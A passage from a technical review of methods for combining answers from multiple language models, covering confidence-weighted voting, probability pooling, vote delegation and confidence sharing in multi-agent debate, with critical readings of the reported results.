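A's win in the example has the same weakness. B and C together give their answer odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so A's answer is the better choice only if A's true accuracy exceeds 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. If A is right just 65% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the majority's answer is more likely to be correct. Calibrating each model on questions with known answers guards against this. Calibration does not help if B and C tend to make the same mistakes, because their two votes are then weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

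### More than two options

For questions with more options, *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p\,m}{1-p},$$

where $m$ is the number of other answers. The formula assumes that an agent that errs is equally likely to pick any of them. Every vote gains the same extra amount, $\ln m$, which helps answers with more votes. In the example, it eventually reverses the result:

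| Options | A's weight | B and C's combined weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.81 | A |
| 4 | 3.30 | 3.01 | A |
| 5 | 3.58 | 3.58 | Tie |
| 10 | 4.39 | 5.21 | B and C |

With ten options, two independent agents that are both wrong will rarely choose the same wrong answer, so their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. This reasoning fails when one wrong answer is especially tempting. There is also more than one way to set $m$. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* bases it on the answers observed on each question, so if only two different answers appear, $m$ is 1 and A wins, even if the question offered ten options.

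### Matching free-text answers

Before a system can count votes, it has to decide which answers are the same. For multiple-choice questions, it can just extract the option letters and compare them. Other kinds of answer need their own rules. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared numbers by value, put mathematical expressions into a standard form, and checked trivia answers against a list of accepted names. They used these rules to compare model answers with the known right answer, but a voting system can use similar rules to compare model answers with each other.

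For one set of questions, an answer was accepted if its F1 score was at least 0.5. F1 measures the overlap in words between two answers. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. "Barack Obama" and "Barack Hussein Obama" score 0.8, which is a sensible match. But "G12C mutation" and "G12D mutation" score 0.5 and would also count as a match, although they name different drug targets.

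The mutual-implication test from semantic entropy compares meaning instead of words, but it splits votes when it is too strict. If B gives only a year and C gives the full date, and the system treats these as different answers, each loses to A under any of the rules above. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) describes later methods that measure how similar two answers are instead of labeling every pair "same" or "different".

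### Pooling whole probability distributions

A vote uses only the confidence an agent has in its own answer. If every agent gives a probability for each option, the system can pool them. A linear pool takes the average, and a logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(a) = \sum_i w_i\,P_i(a), \qquad P_{\text{log}}(a) \propto \prod_i P_i(a)^{w_i}$$

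B and C are each 60% sure of their answer, which leaves 40% for A's. The linear pool with equal weights gives A's answer (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.57, so it picks A's answer. Adding the three voters' confidences picked B and C's answer because that sum ignores the 40% B and C each leave for A's. A logarithmic pool with weights of one third gives A's answer 0.61. With weights of 1, the logarithmic pool is the log-odds rule and gives A's answer 0.80.

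The right weights depend on how much evidence the agents share. Suppose three agents each report 80% for the same option. If they rely on the same evidence, the pooled figure should stay at 80%, as it does with weights of one third. If their evidence is independent, weights of 1 are correct, and the pooled figure rises to 98.5%.

The two pools can also pick different answers. If one agent gives X a probability of 0.99 and two others give Y 0.75 each, the linear pool narrowly favours Y, while the logarithmic pool favours X. A single agent can veto an answer in a logarithmic pool by giving it a probability of zero, but it can move the average in a linear pool of three by at most a third. The linear pool is therefore safer when some agents may be badly overconfident, but it wastes information when the agents' confidences are calibrated and their evidence is independent.

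### Following the most confident agent

The simplest rule is to take the most confident answer. When two agents disagree on a two-option question, this gives the same result as the log-odds rule, because the higher confidence always has the higher log-odds. With more agents, it ignores how many of them agree. One agent at 81% would beat three at 80% who all chose the other answer, even though the three would be right about 94% of the time if the agents' errors were independent.

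Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested the idea on pairs of people in *Optimally interacting minds*. They showed each pair two brief displays and asked which one contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. Each person decided alone, and partners who disagreed then talked until they reached a joint answer. Fifteen pairs of similar ability did better together than their better member did alone. This advantage disappeared in another 14 pairs who could share only their choices, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. A further 11 pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they kept the advantage. Sharing confidence therefore seemed to matter more than knowing how often each partner had been right.

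The results fitted a model in which a pair's sensitivity depends on those of its members, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Sensitivity measures how sharply a person's choices respond to a difference in contrast. Two equally sensitive partners gain 41% in sensitivity by deciding together. But if one partner is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other, the pair does worse than its better member, even when both report their confidence accurately. When the experimenters secretly added noise to one partner's display, the pairs lost their joint advantage, and most of the very unequal pairs did worse than their better member.

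Honest confidence can do harm. The formula follows if each person reports the contrast difference they perceived, divided by their own usual amount of noise, and the pair adds the two numbers. Both people's reports then have the same spread, so the weaker partner's noise counts as much as the stronger partner's. Rescaling every language model's confidence to the same average and spread, as Soiffer and colleagues did, causes the same problem.

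Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, combined people's answers without having them confer. He paired people of similar accuracy who had done the contrast task alone, adjusted for differences in their usual confidence, and took the more confident answer on each trial. Across 19 pairs, this rule was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9%.

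Koriat then used comparisons of line lengths and areas that included many items on which most people choose wrongly.

| Whose answer | Most people right | Most people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The more confident person's | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| The better member's | 82.5% | 26.6% |

On the misleading items, the rule did worse than even the weaker member, who was right 25.2% of the time. Taking the less confident answer would have given 31.9%. Koriat attributes this to people being more confident in widely shared answers, whether or not they are true. If two people disagree about whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

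*Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) compared the rule of following the more confident person with real conversation in 29 pairs. The rule beat the better member only when the weaker one had more than about 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity. For partners of nearly equal ability, it worked as well as interacting. Unequal partners did better by interacting, and pairs tended to follow the person whose confidence had better separated right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling both people's confidence to a common average and spread helped similar partners slightly and hurt dissimilar ones.

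All these experiments tested people's visual judgements, so their thresholds may not hold for language models. The danger from misleading questions could well carry over, since a model may also be most confident in a familiar answer. Someone using the rule usually cannot tell which questions are misleading. Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) studied people's repeated judgements in *Harnessing the wisdom* and concluded that averaging confidence is safer than following the highest confidence when the type of question is unknown.

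### Weighting one model's samples

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, added confidence to self-consistency, the majority vote among repeated answers from one model. The model writes $m$ answers with reasoning and then rates each one. The system turns the ratings $c_i$ into weights and picks the answer with the largest total:

$$\tilde c_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/T}}, \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i=a]\,\tilde c_i$$

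Here $T$ sets how much differences in confidence count, and it has nothing to do with how the model samples its tokens. Suppose three samples answer 12 with ratings of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and two answer 15 with 0.90 and 0.92. At $T = 1$, the answer 12 wins with 58% of the weight. At $T = 0.1$, the answer 15 wins with 64%. A very large $T$ gives a plain majority vote, and a $T$ close to zero selects the answer with the highest single rating.

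In tests of nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions, the signal that worked best was P(True). Here, P(True) is the probability that a model gives to the token 1 when asked to rate its own answer 0 or 1. Asking adds only about 20 tokens to process and one to generate.

| Signal | Calibration error after rescaling | Right answer rated above a wrong one to the same question | Plain-vote samples needed to match 10 weighted samples |
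|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated signal was the least useful. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. If it reports 0.95 confidence for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated and separates right answers from wrong ones very well across the whole test. But all answers to the same question get the same confidence, so the scores cannot help choose among them in a vote. They therefore propose measuring discrimination within each question, which the table's third column shows. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, so even P(True) was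 only modestly informative.

The method mostly saves computation. Ten samples weighted by P(True) were worth 18.6 plain votes, but they raised accuracy by only a relative 1.1%, such as from 70% to 70.8%. Choosing $T$ well was important, and the researchers tuned it on a tenth of the questions, using known answers. When they used the raw P(True) ratings as weights, ten samples were worth only 14.8 plain votes. This may explain why Wang and colleagues gained nothing when they weighted PaLM's votes by length-normalised probability, since the weights were too similar to change many results.

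P(True) does not always work. When Sakai and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, at a high sampling temperature of 1.5, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. They calculated the AUROC across all questions together, so P(True) could still have been somewhat useful for comparing answers to the same question.

### Choosing among different models

Samples from one model share a confidence scale, but different models do not. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, get around this by having every model score every answer. Their system first asks each model for an answer and accepts a clear majority if there is one. Otherwise, it feeds each finished answer through all $N$ models and reads off the probability that each model gives to every token. The score of answer $Y_j$,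 which has $L_j$ tokens $y_{j,t}$, is

$$\text{Score}(Y_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{t=1}^{L_j}\log P_i(y_{j,t}\mid x, y_{j,<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question. The highest score wins. Suppose A's answer gets −0.10 from A itself but −0.60 and −0.50 from B and C, while B's answer gets −0.30 from A, −0.20 from B and −0.25 from C. A is the most confident author, but B's answer wins by −0.25 to −0.40.

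The researchers call this score calibrated because it averages over the models, but it is not fitted to known answers and is not a probability of being right. The score is a logarithmic pool, so one model that assigns an answer a very low probability can keep it from being chosen. It also depends on the wording and reasoning as well as the final answer. Three models require nine scoring passes, which are much faster than writing new answers because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. Each model must be able to report probabilities for text that another model wrote.

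The experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Ministral and Llama 3.1. With one answer from each model, scoring raised accuracy on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, to 89.0%, from 83.9% for a majority vote that settled ties at random. On six subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the paper reports a rise from 54.5% to 57.9%, but its own subject scores average 56.5%, which makes the gain 2.0 points instead of 3.4. The paper does not compare the method with using the answer from Qwen, the strongest model, whenever there is no majority.

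On GSM8K, accuracy with one answer per model rose from 47.9% to 70.0%, which was also the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly. The 71.0% reported for scoring every question, including those with a clear majority, is hard to accept because it exceeds that share, which is impossible if the models' answers were the same. With three answers from each model, the gain was much smaller, from 76.2% to 77.2%. A plain vote over nine answers from Qwen alone reached 82.6%, so on this test adding the two weaker models lowered accuracy by more than the scoring raised it.

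### Passing on part of a vote

An unsure voter can also give part of its vote to others. Sakai and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. It keeps a share $\alpha$ of its vote and passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning is similar. The share it keeps is larger when its eight answers agree more. Those that receive votes keep part of them and pass on the rest, until all the votes have settled on answers.

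On one philosophy question, ten groups chose the wrong answer, D, and six chose the right one, I. Weighting by $\alpha$ alone would have kept D ahead, 2.87 to 1.96. But the D groups had reasoned in unrelated ways, and on average their reasoning was closer to the I groups' reasoning than to each other's. As a result, 53% of the votes they delegated went to the I groups, and answer I won, 8.94 to 7.06.

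Sakai and colleagues derived a condition for such reversals. If $k_A$ of the $n$ groups form the majority and $k_B$ the minority, the minority wins when

$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > k_A - k_B, \qquad r = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of a side's delegated votes that goes to the other side. For the philosophy question, the left side is 5.4 and the right side 4. The formula treats all groups on a side as identical, but it still predicted the winner on 96.5% of the contested questions they checked.

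Delegation answered 42.2% of all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 40.7% for the majority vote among the groups. Choosing the right answer whenever at least one group gave it would have scored 44.7%. Delegation corrected the majority on 366 contested questions and replaced a right majority answer with a wrong one on 185. In some of its failures, the model gave its wrong answer more consistently than its right one.

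The gain from delegation appears to depend on similarity of reasoning as well as on how much of its vote each group keeps. The researchers credit only the amount kept, because refining the choice of recipients did not help, but that seems too strong. If every group split its remainder equally among the others, the result would be almost the same as a vote weighted by $\alpha$. When the researchers skipped a step that brings out differences in reasoning, the shares became nearly equal and the gain over majority voting disappeared. All the voters came from one small model, so the experiment doesn't show how well delegation would work among different models.

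### When weighting is worth the trouble

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority vote is the best rule when all agents are equally accurate and there is no other information about their answers, because their log-odds weights are then equal. The more their accuracies differ, the more a weighted vote should gain over a plain majority vote.

Yu and colleagues compared weighted voting with a plain vote, using five open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 12 tests. In each of the 60 combinations of model and test, the voters were eight copies of the model with different prompts, and each vote's weight was its prompt's accuracy. Weighting added an average of 4.4 percentage points over a plain vote in the seven combinations where the standard deviation of the prompts' accuracy was more than 0.225 times the mean, and 1.1 points in the other 53. If the mean accuracy is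 40%, that threshold is a standard deviation of nine points.

These gains are optimistic because the researchers computed the weights from the same questions they tested them on. On new questions, errors in the estimated accuracies would reduce the benefit, and a gain of about one point could disappear. When all eight voters had the same prompt, weighting changed accuracy by −0.7 to +1.8 points.

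The weights in this experiment were fixed for each prompt and did not depend on confidence. Confidence can vary from one answer to the next, so it can improve a vote even among equally accurate agents, as it did for Taubenfeld and colleagues. In a group of different models, calibrated confidence can reflect both a model's past accuracy and its certainty on the current question.

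## What happens when debating models are told how confident the others are?

Models that see one another's confidence during a debate have usually scored zero to five percentage points higher than models that debate without this information. The biggest gains came when two different models exchanged calibrated confidence scores. Copies of the same small model gained little or nothing from exchanging uncalibrated scores.

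Debating agents can read one another's confidence scores alongside the arguments, and the system can use the scores to choose among the agents' final answers. Many experiments do both at once, so higher accuracy alone does not show that the agents used the scores.

### A round table with stated confidence

*RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) sets up a discussion among three models: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each model first answers alone, writing out its reasoning and stating a confidence between 0 and 1. If the answers differ, each model receives a prompt that groups matching answers and shows how many models chose each one, with their explanations and confidence. The model must say which views it agrees or disagrees with and why, then give an updated answer, explanation and confidence. The discussion ends when all three models agree or after three rounds.

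The prompt also contains examples meant to teach each model how to persuade the others. The examples for each model are four questions that it first got wrong but answered correctly after reading a person's explanation. The other two models see these questions and explanations during the discussion.

The system takes a weighted vote at the end of each round. Stated confidence tends to bunch near the top of the scale, so Chen and colleagues first spread the values out with a fixed step function:

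$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if } p = 1.0 \\ 0.8 & \text{if } 0.9 \le p < 1.0 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.8 \le p < 0.9 \\ 0.3 & \text{if } 0.6 < p < 0.8 \\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The answer with the largest total wins. Suppose two models answer "yes" with a confidence of 0.75 each, and the third answers "no" with 0.95. With raw confidence, "yes" wins by 1.50 to 0.95. After rescaling, "no" wins by 0.8 to 0.6, and the log-odds rule would also choose "no". Without rescaling, one model can never outvote two others that each state a confidence above 0.5, so the weighted vote would nearly always match a plain majority vote. But the function rescales all three models' confidence in the same way, so it cannot correct for one model being more overconfident than the others.

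On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, ReConcile scored 79.0%. The best debate among three copies of one model scored 71.3%. To find out which parts of the protocol mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full protocol | 79.0% ± 1.6 |
| No confidence in the discussion, and a plain majority vote | 77.7% ± 1.3 |
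| Answers not sorted into groups | 76.7% ± 2.5 |
| No examples of persuasive explanations | 74.5% ± 1.7 |
| Three copies of ChatGPT instead of three models | 72.2% ± 2.1 |

The margins are standard deviations over at least three runs on the same questions. Removing confidence altogether lowered the score by 1.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Using three copies of one model lowered it by 6.8 points.

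In the appendix's comparison of voting methods on StrategyQA, the weighted vote scored 79.0%, a plain majority vote 77.1%, and following the most confident agent 74.7%. In another comparison, the researchers tried five versions of the step function, along with raw confidence and a plain vote. All seven scored between 76% and 79% on StrategyQA and between 82% and 85% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The chosen function scored highest, but its scores match the main results, so the researchers seem to have picked it using the same questions they tested it on. They say that an unweighted vote and one weighted by raw confidence "also work well in practice".

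The discussion contributed more than the weights did. A weighted vote scored 74.3% on the agents' first answers and 79.0% after two rounds of discussion. Weights also matter only while the agents disagree. Chen and colleagues report that the agents agreed on every question by the third round, which would make all voting rules equivalent. That cannot be quite right, because the team scored 78.7% after that round and no agent scored above 77.0%. On GSM8K, a plain vote over nine answers from ChatGPT alone scored 85.7%, about the same as the team's 85.3%.

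### Calibrated scores in the debate history

Lin and Hooi calibrated each agent's confidence scores separately and included them in the text that the agents read. Their protocol, ConfMAD, pairs GPT-4o-mini with either Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B or Microsoft's Phi-4.

Each agent first gives its reasoning and an answer. The system then obtains a confidence score from 0 to 100, using either the length-normalised probability of the answer's tokens, excluding the reasoning, or a number the agent states when asked. It calibrates the score and attaches it to the agent's message. In each of two more rounds, GPT-4o-mini responds first, and its partner reads the new message before replying. The prompt instructs both agents to "PAY SPECIAL ATTENTION to these confidence scores" and to examine low-confidence answers further. At the end, the system takes the answer with the higher confidence.

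In one published debate, the models were asked which crops archaeologists had found at Yangshao sites in China. GPT-4o-mini answered beans, millet and maize, with a confidence of 71. LLaMA answered millet, cabbage and rice, with a confidence of 85, and pointed out that maize came from the Americas and reached Asia much later. GPT-4o-mini switched to LLaMA's answer, mentioning both the scores and the argument. In the last round, it justified its choice by citing LLaMA's "high confidence score of 92", although LLaMA's scores were 85 and 84. The argument about maize might well have changed its answer without the scores, so examples like this can't show what the scores contributed.

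The main results compare ConfMAD with the same debate without any mention of confidence. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA together scored 78.3% without confidence and 83.3% with token-probability confidence calibrated by Platt scaling. With the same kind of confidence score, gains ranged from 1.1 to 5.4 points across the two pairs of models and four tests.

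### How much of the gain comes from the tie-break?

The two versions of the debate also end differently. Without confidence scores, the system takes a majority vote, which is always tied when two agents disagree. It breaks these ties at random, so its expected accuracy is the average of the two agents' accuracies. ConfMAD breaks them in favour of the more confident agent, which could raise accuracy even if the agents had ignored every score during the debate.

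Lin and Hooi also report how often each agent was right at the end, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. These are the figures for MMLU:

| | GPT-4o-mini | LLaMA | Average of the two | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without confidence | 79.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| ConfMAD | 81.4% | 83.4% | 82.4% | 83.3% |

About 4.1 points of the gain came from better answers by the agents, and only 0.9 came from the tie-break. Across all eight combinations of test and partner, the agents' average accuracy rose by 3.2 points, and choosing by confidence added another 0.5. So the scores, or the instructions that came with them, changed how the agents debated.

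But LLaMA scored 82.0% on MMLU when it worked alone. Debating with the weaker GPT-4o-mini lowered that to 76.7%, and most of the gain from adding confidence only recovered this loss. Using the calibration questions to identify the stronger model, and then always taking its answer, would have scored 82.0% without any debate. ConfMAD beat that simple rule by 1.3 points, a difference small enough to be chance with 2,000 questions.

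Calibration probably helped because it let the agents see which of them was usually more reliable. On MMLU questions where exactly one of the two agents was right at first and their confidence scores differed, the right agent had the higher score only 44% of the time with raw token probabilities. Platt scaling raised this to 62%, and the accuracy of the debate rose from 80.4% to 83.3%. The results for stated confidence fit this explanation less well. The right agent had the higher raw score only 47.5% of the time, yet the debate scored 82.9%, almost the same as the 83.1% after calibration. On MATH, a set of competition problems, raw stated confidence did slightly better than calibrated confidence when LLaMA was the partner.

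The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how the same scores would have done with no debate at all. Suppose the system simply took the more confident agent's first answer. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracies of the first answers and $N$ the number of questions. Let $W$ be the number of disputed questions on which the right agent had the higher confidence, and $L$ the number on which it had the lower. Then

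$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} + \frac{W - L}{2N}.$$

The first term is what random tie-breaking would give, and the second is what confidence adds. The estimates below use token probabilities with Platt scaling and assume that each model's first answers were as accurate as those it gave when working alone. BIGGSM is a set of long arithmetic word problems.

| Test and partner of GPT-4o-mini | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | More confident first answer (estimate) | ConfMAD |
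|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA | 82.0% | 78.3% | 81.4% | 83.3% |
| MMLU, Phi-4 | 78.2% | 80.5% | 80.6% | 83.5% |
| BIGGSM, LLaMA | 62.8% | 62.1% | 70.1% | 63.2% |
| BIGGSM, Phi-4 | 76.0% | 69.3% | 77.5% | 74.7% |

On MMLU, debate improved accuracy by two to three points over using the initial confidence scores alone. It also helped on MATH and on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, but it hurt on BIGGSM. Before the BIGGSM debates, the agent with the right answer had the higher score on about 80% of disputed questions, but much of that advantage was gone by the end. Phi-4 alone did better on this test than any debate it took part in, the best of which reached 74.8%.

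Even where the debate did better, it used more computation. ConfMAD generates six answers per question, while following the more confident first answer takes two. Lin and Hooi did not compare ConfMAD with a vote over six answers from the stronger model. When all three models debated together, sharing confidence still helped, but less than it did with two. The gain may also depend on the models and tasks. When Elahi and colleagues re-tested ConfMAD on 30 pairs of open models, its accuracy was close to that of a plain debate.

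### Changing how much attention an agent gets

In DebUnc, a debate protocol by Yoffe and colleagues, an unweighted majority vote always decides the final answer, so confidence can affect the result only by changing what the agents write. Three copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, answer a question and then revise their answers over two more rounds. After each round, the system computes every agent's uncertainty $u_i$, either as mean token entropy or with TokenSAR.

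One version puts the result in the prompt. It inverts each uncertainty, $c_i = 1/u_i$, and rescales the values so that the $n$ agents average 5:

$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j}\,(5n - 1) + \frac{1}{n}$$

The method then rounds the scores to whole numbers and keeps them between 1 and 10. Agents with entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 get scores of 8, 4 and 2. Entropies of 2, 4 and 8 would give the same scores, because the method only compares the agents with one another. If all three agents are guessing, their scores still average about 5, so the scores don't show that the whole group is uncertain.

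The other version leaves the text alone and changes how the model reads it. When a language model produces a token, its attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight, which sets how strongly that token influences the next one. DebUnc increases the weights of words written by confident agents. If token $i$ has weight $w_i$ and belongs to the answer of agent $j$, the new weight $w'_i$ is

$$a_i = w_i\,m_j, \qquad m_j = \frac{1}{u_j}, \qquad w'_i = a_i\,\frac{\sum_{k \in T} w_k}{\sum_{k \in T} a_k},$$

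where $T$ is the set of all tokens in the answers being rescaled. The paper's prose describes the first step as dividing by $m_j$, but its formula multiplies, and the formula must be the intended version. Since $m_j$ is the inverse of uncertainty, dividing would direct attention to the least certain agent.

Suppose the model gives 40% of its attention to the question and 20% to each of three earlier answers, whose entropies are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The multipliers are 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The last step keeps the answers' total at 60%, so they get 34%, 17% and 9%, and the question stays at 40%.

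In this example, the system rescales attention to all three answers, including the agent's own. A variant rescales attention only to the other agents' answers. If the agent with an entropy of 0.8 is writing, the variant leaves its own earlier answer at 20% and splits the remaining 40% into 27% and 13% for the other two. Therefore, only the first version reduces an unsure agent's attention to its own mistake.

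Attention scaling requires access to the model's internals, so it works only with open models. Yoffe and colleagues also point out that turning down an agent's weight does not remove all of that agent's influence. The model reads the answers in order, so its internal representation of the third agent's answer already contains information from the second agent's.

### What a perfect signal would add

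The researchers also ran the debates with a perfect signal, using the known answers to mark each agent as certain when it was right and uncertain when it was wrong. In the prompt, right agents got a score of 10 and wrong ones a score of 1. In the attention versions, the multiplier was 1 for a right agent and 0.00001 for a wrong one.

Without any confidence, the debates had an average accuracy of 0.53 ± 0.01. The averages with confidence were:

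| How confidence reaches the agents | Mean token entropy | TokenSAR | Perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 0.53 ± 0.01 | 0.57 ± 0.01 |
| Attention to the other agents' answers | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.01 |
| Attention to all answers | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.01 |

The averages cover MMLU (counted twice, with and without worked examples in the prompt), GSM8K, simple arithmetic, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The margins are 95% confidence intervals over five runs on the same 100 questions per test, so they exclude the uncertainty from using so few questions. Even without that uncertainty, the interval for the best real signal (0.53 to 0.57) overlaps the one for no confidence signal (0.52 to 0.54). On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 0.48 ± 0.03 to 0.52 ± 0.10.

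The gap between 0.55 and 0.67 shows that the real signals were a major limitation. Mean token entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.627, where 0.5 is chance. When the signal was perfect, Mistral-7B could use it through its attention, and accuracy was 14 points higher than in a debate without confidence signals.

The 0.67 comes from a perfect signal, which is an answer key, so it isn't a realistic target for better uncertainty signals. A system with an answer key could pick a right answer directly whenever any agent gave one. The key is also applied after each round. If all three agents are wrong, their multipliers are equal and cancel out, but the agents then write new answers, and as soon as one is right, the key shifts the others' attention to it, which no real signal could do reliably.

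A second limitation of the prompt version is that the agents evidently made little use of the confidence numbers. Accuracy reached only 0.57 even when every right answer was labelled 10 and every wrong one 1. With those labels, whenever some agents were right and others wrong, choosing the answer labelled 10 would always have been correct. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents may ignore or misuse one another's confidence unless they are trained to use it.

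Yoffe and colleagues also plotted the gain in accuracy against the AUROC of the signal. When the system rescaled attention to all answers, each extra 0.1 of AUROC went with about 6% more accuracy relative to a plain debate. When the prompt included the scores instead, the increase was less than 2%. These slopes depend heavily on the perfect signal, because it has an AUROC of 1 and the real signals averaged about 0.62. They are therefore weak evidence about what a signal with an AUROC of 0.8 would achieve.

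Repeating the experiment with Llama-3-8B, a more capable model, gave smaller gains. Accuracy was 0.63 ± 0.01 without confidence information and 0.64 ± 0.01 with entropy and attention to all answers. With the perfect signal, accuracy was 0.67 through the prompt and 0.73 through attention.

### Copies of one model gain less

A more recent comparison suggests that adding raw uncertainty scores to the prompt does little for copies of the same small model. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested debates among four copies of the same model, for each of four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One version showed each agent an uncertainty score for every other agent's answer, computed as the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. The idea came from ConfMAD, but *Hear Both Sides* describes no calibration step.

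The researchers' own method goes further. Before each new round, another language model reads all the answers and keeps those that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The agents then see only the answers it kept, along with their uncertainty scores and the result of the last vote. The aim is to stop several copies of the same mistake from drowning out a right answer. The table gives the average accuracy on six tests, over three runs:

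| Model | Majority vote, no debate | Plain debate | Debate with uncertainty scores | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 51.5% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 54.6% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 71.1% |

Sharing confidence scores raised debate accuracy from 62.1% to 62.2%, averaged over the four models. A majority vote on the agents' first answers did better, at 63.3%, even though the researchers credited each debate with the better of its two rounds. When each agent could see only some of the others, the scores helped slightly more, raising accuracy by 0.8 points.

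Removing the scores from the full method also made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with the two Qwen models on arithmetic and formal logic:

| Model and test | Full method | Without uncertainty scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 74.7% ± 1.2 | 73.5% ± 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, formal logic | 36.2% ± 3.0 | 35.7% ± 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, arithmetic | 79.7% ± 6.0 | 78.2% ± 3.5 |
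| Qwen2.5-3B, formal logic | 43.4% ± 1.7 | 42.4% ± 1.7 |

Accuracy fell in all four cases, so there may be a small real benefit, but each drop was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Using confidence to decide which messages to delete was riskier. A rival method that discards the less confident half of the answers averaged 60.7%, below plain debate, and with Llama3.1-8B it scored 7.5 points lower.

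ConfMAD gained more, probably in part because its two agents were different models. Calibrated scores could then help the agents see which of them was usually more reliable on a given kind of question. Copies of one model are equally reliable on average, so their scores have to distinguish which copy is right on a particular question, which is much harder.

### How much the numbers tell another agent

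The confidence scores that models state before a debate often do little to help other agents tell right answers from wrong ones. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that stated confidence across 24,500 first answers to MMLU-Pro questions averaged 99.5 for right answers and 97.2 for wrong ones. Stated confidence also did little to predict which agents would change their answers. In a smaller group of cases, initial confidence was 97.4 for agents that kept their answers and 96.7 for those that gave in to another agent without a new reason of their own.

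Models' confidence in later rounds of a debate may mostly repeat their confidence in the first. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examined debates among copies of one model about whether a source supports a claim. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with being right. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for answers between 0.6 and 0.7. Confidence would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing which agent to follow.

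An agent's uncertainty may also affect a debate when no confidence scores are shown. In *Herd Behavior* (2025), a model answered a question and then saw a different answer from a peer. It switched more often when it had given its own answer a low probability or the peer's answer a high one. Since an unsure agent is already easier to persuade, displaying its confidence score adds something only if the score tells the other agents more than they can infer from its answer and reasons.

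### Newer reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 to 2025 that are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The closest direct test on newer models is *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), in which OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5-nano debated logic puzzles with Qwen-turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all small commercial models. The models had to work out which characters always tell the truth, which always lie, and which is a spy who may do either.

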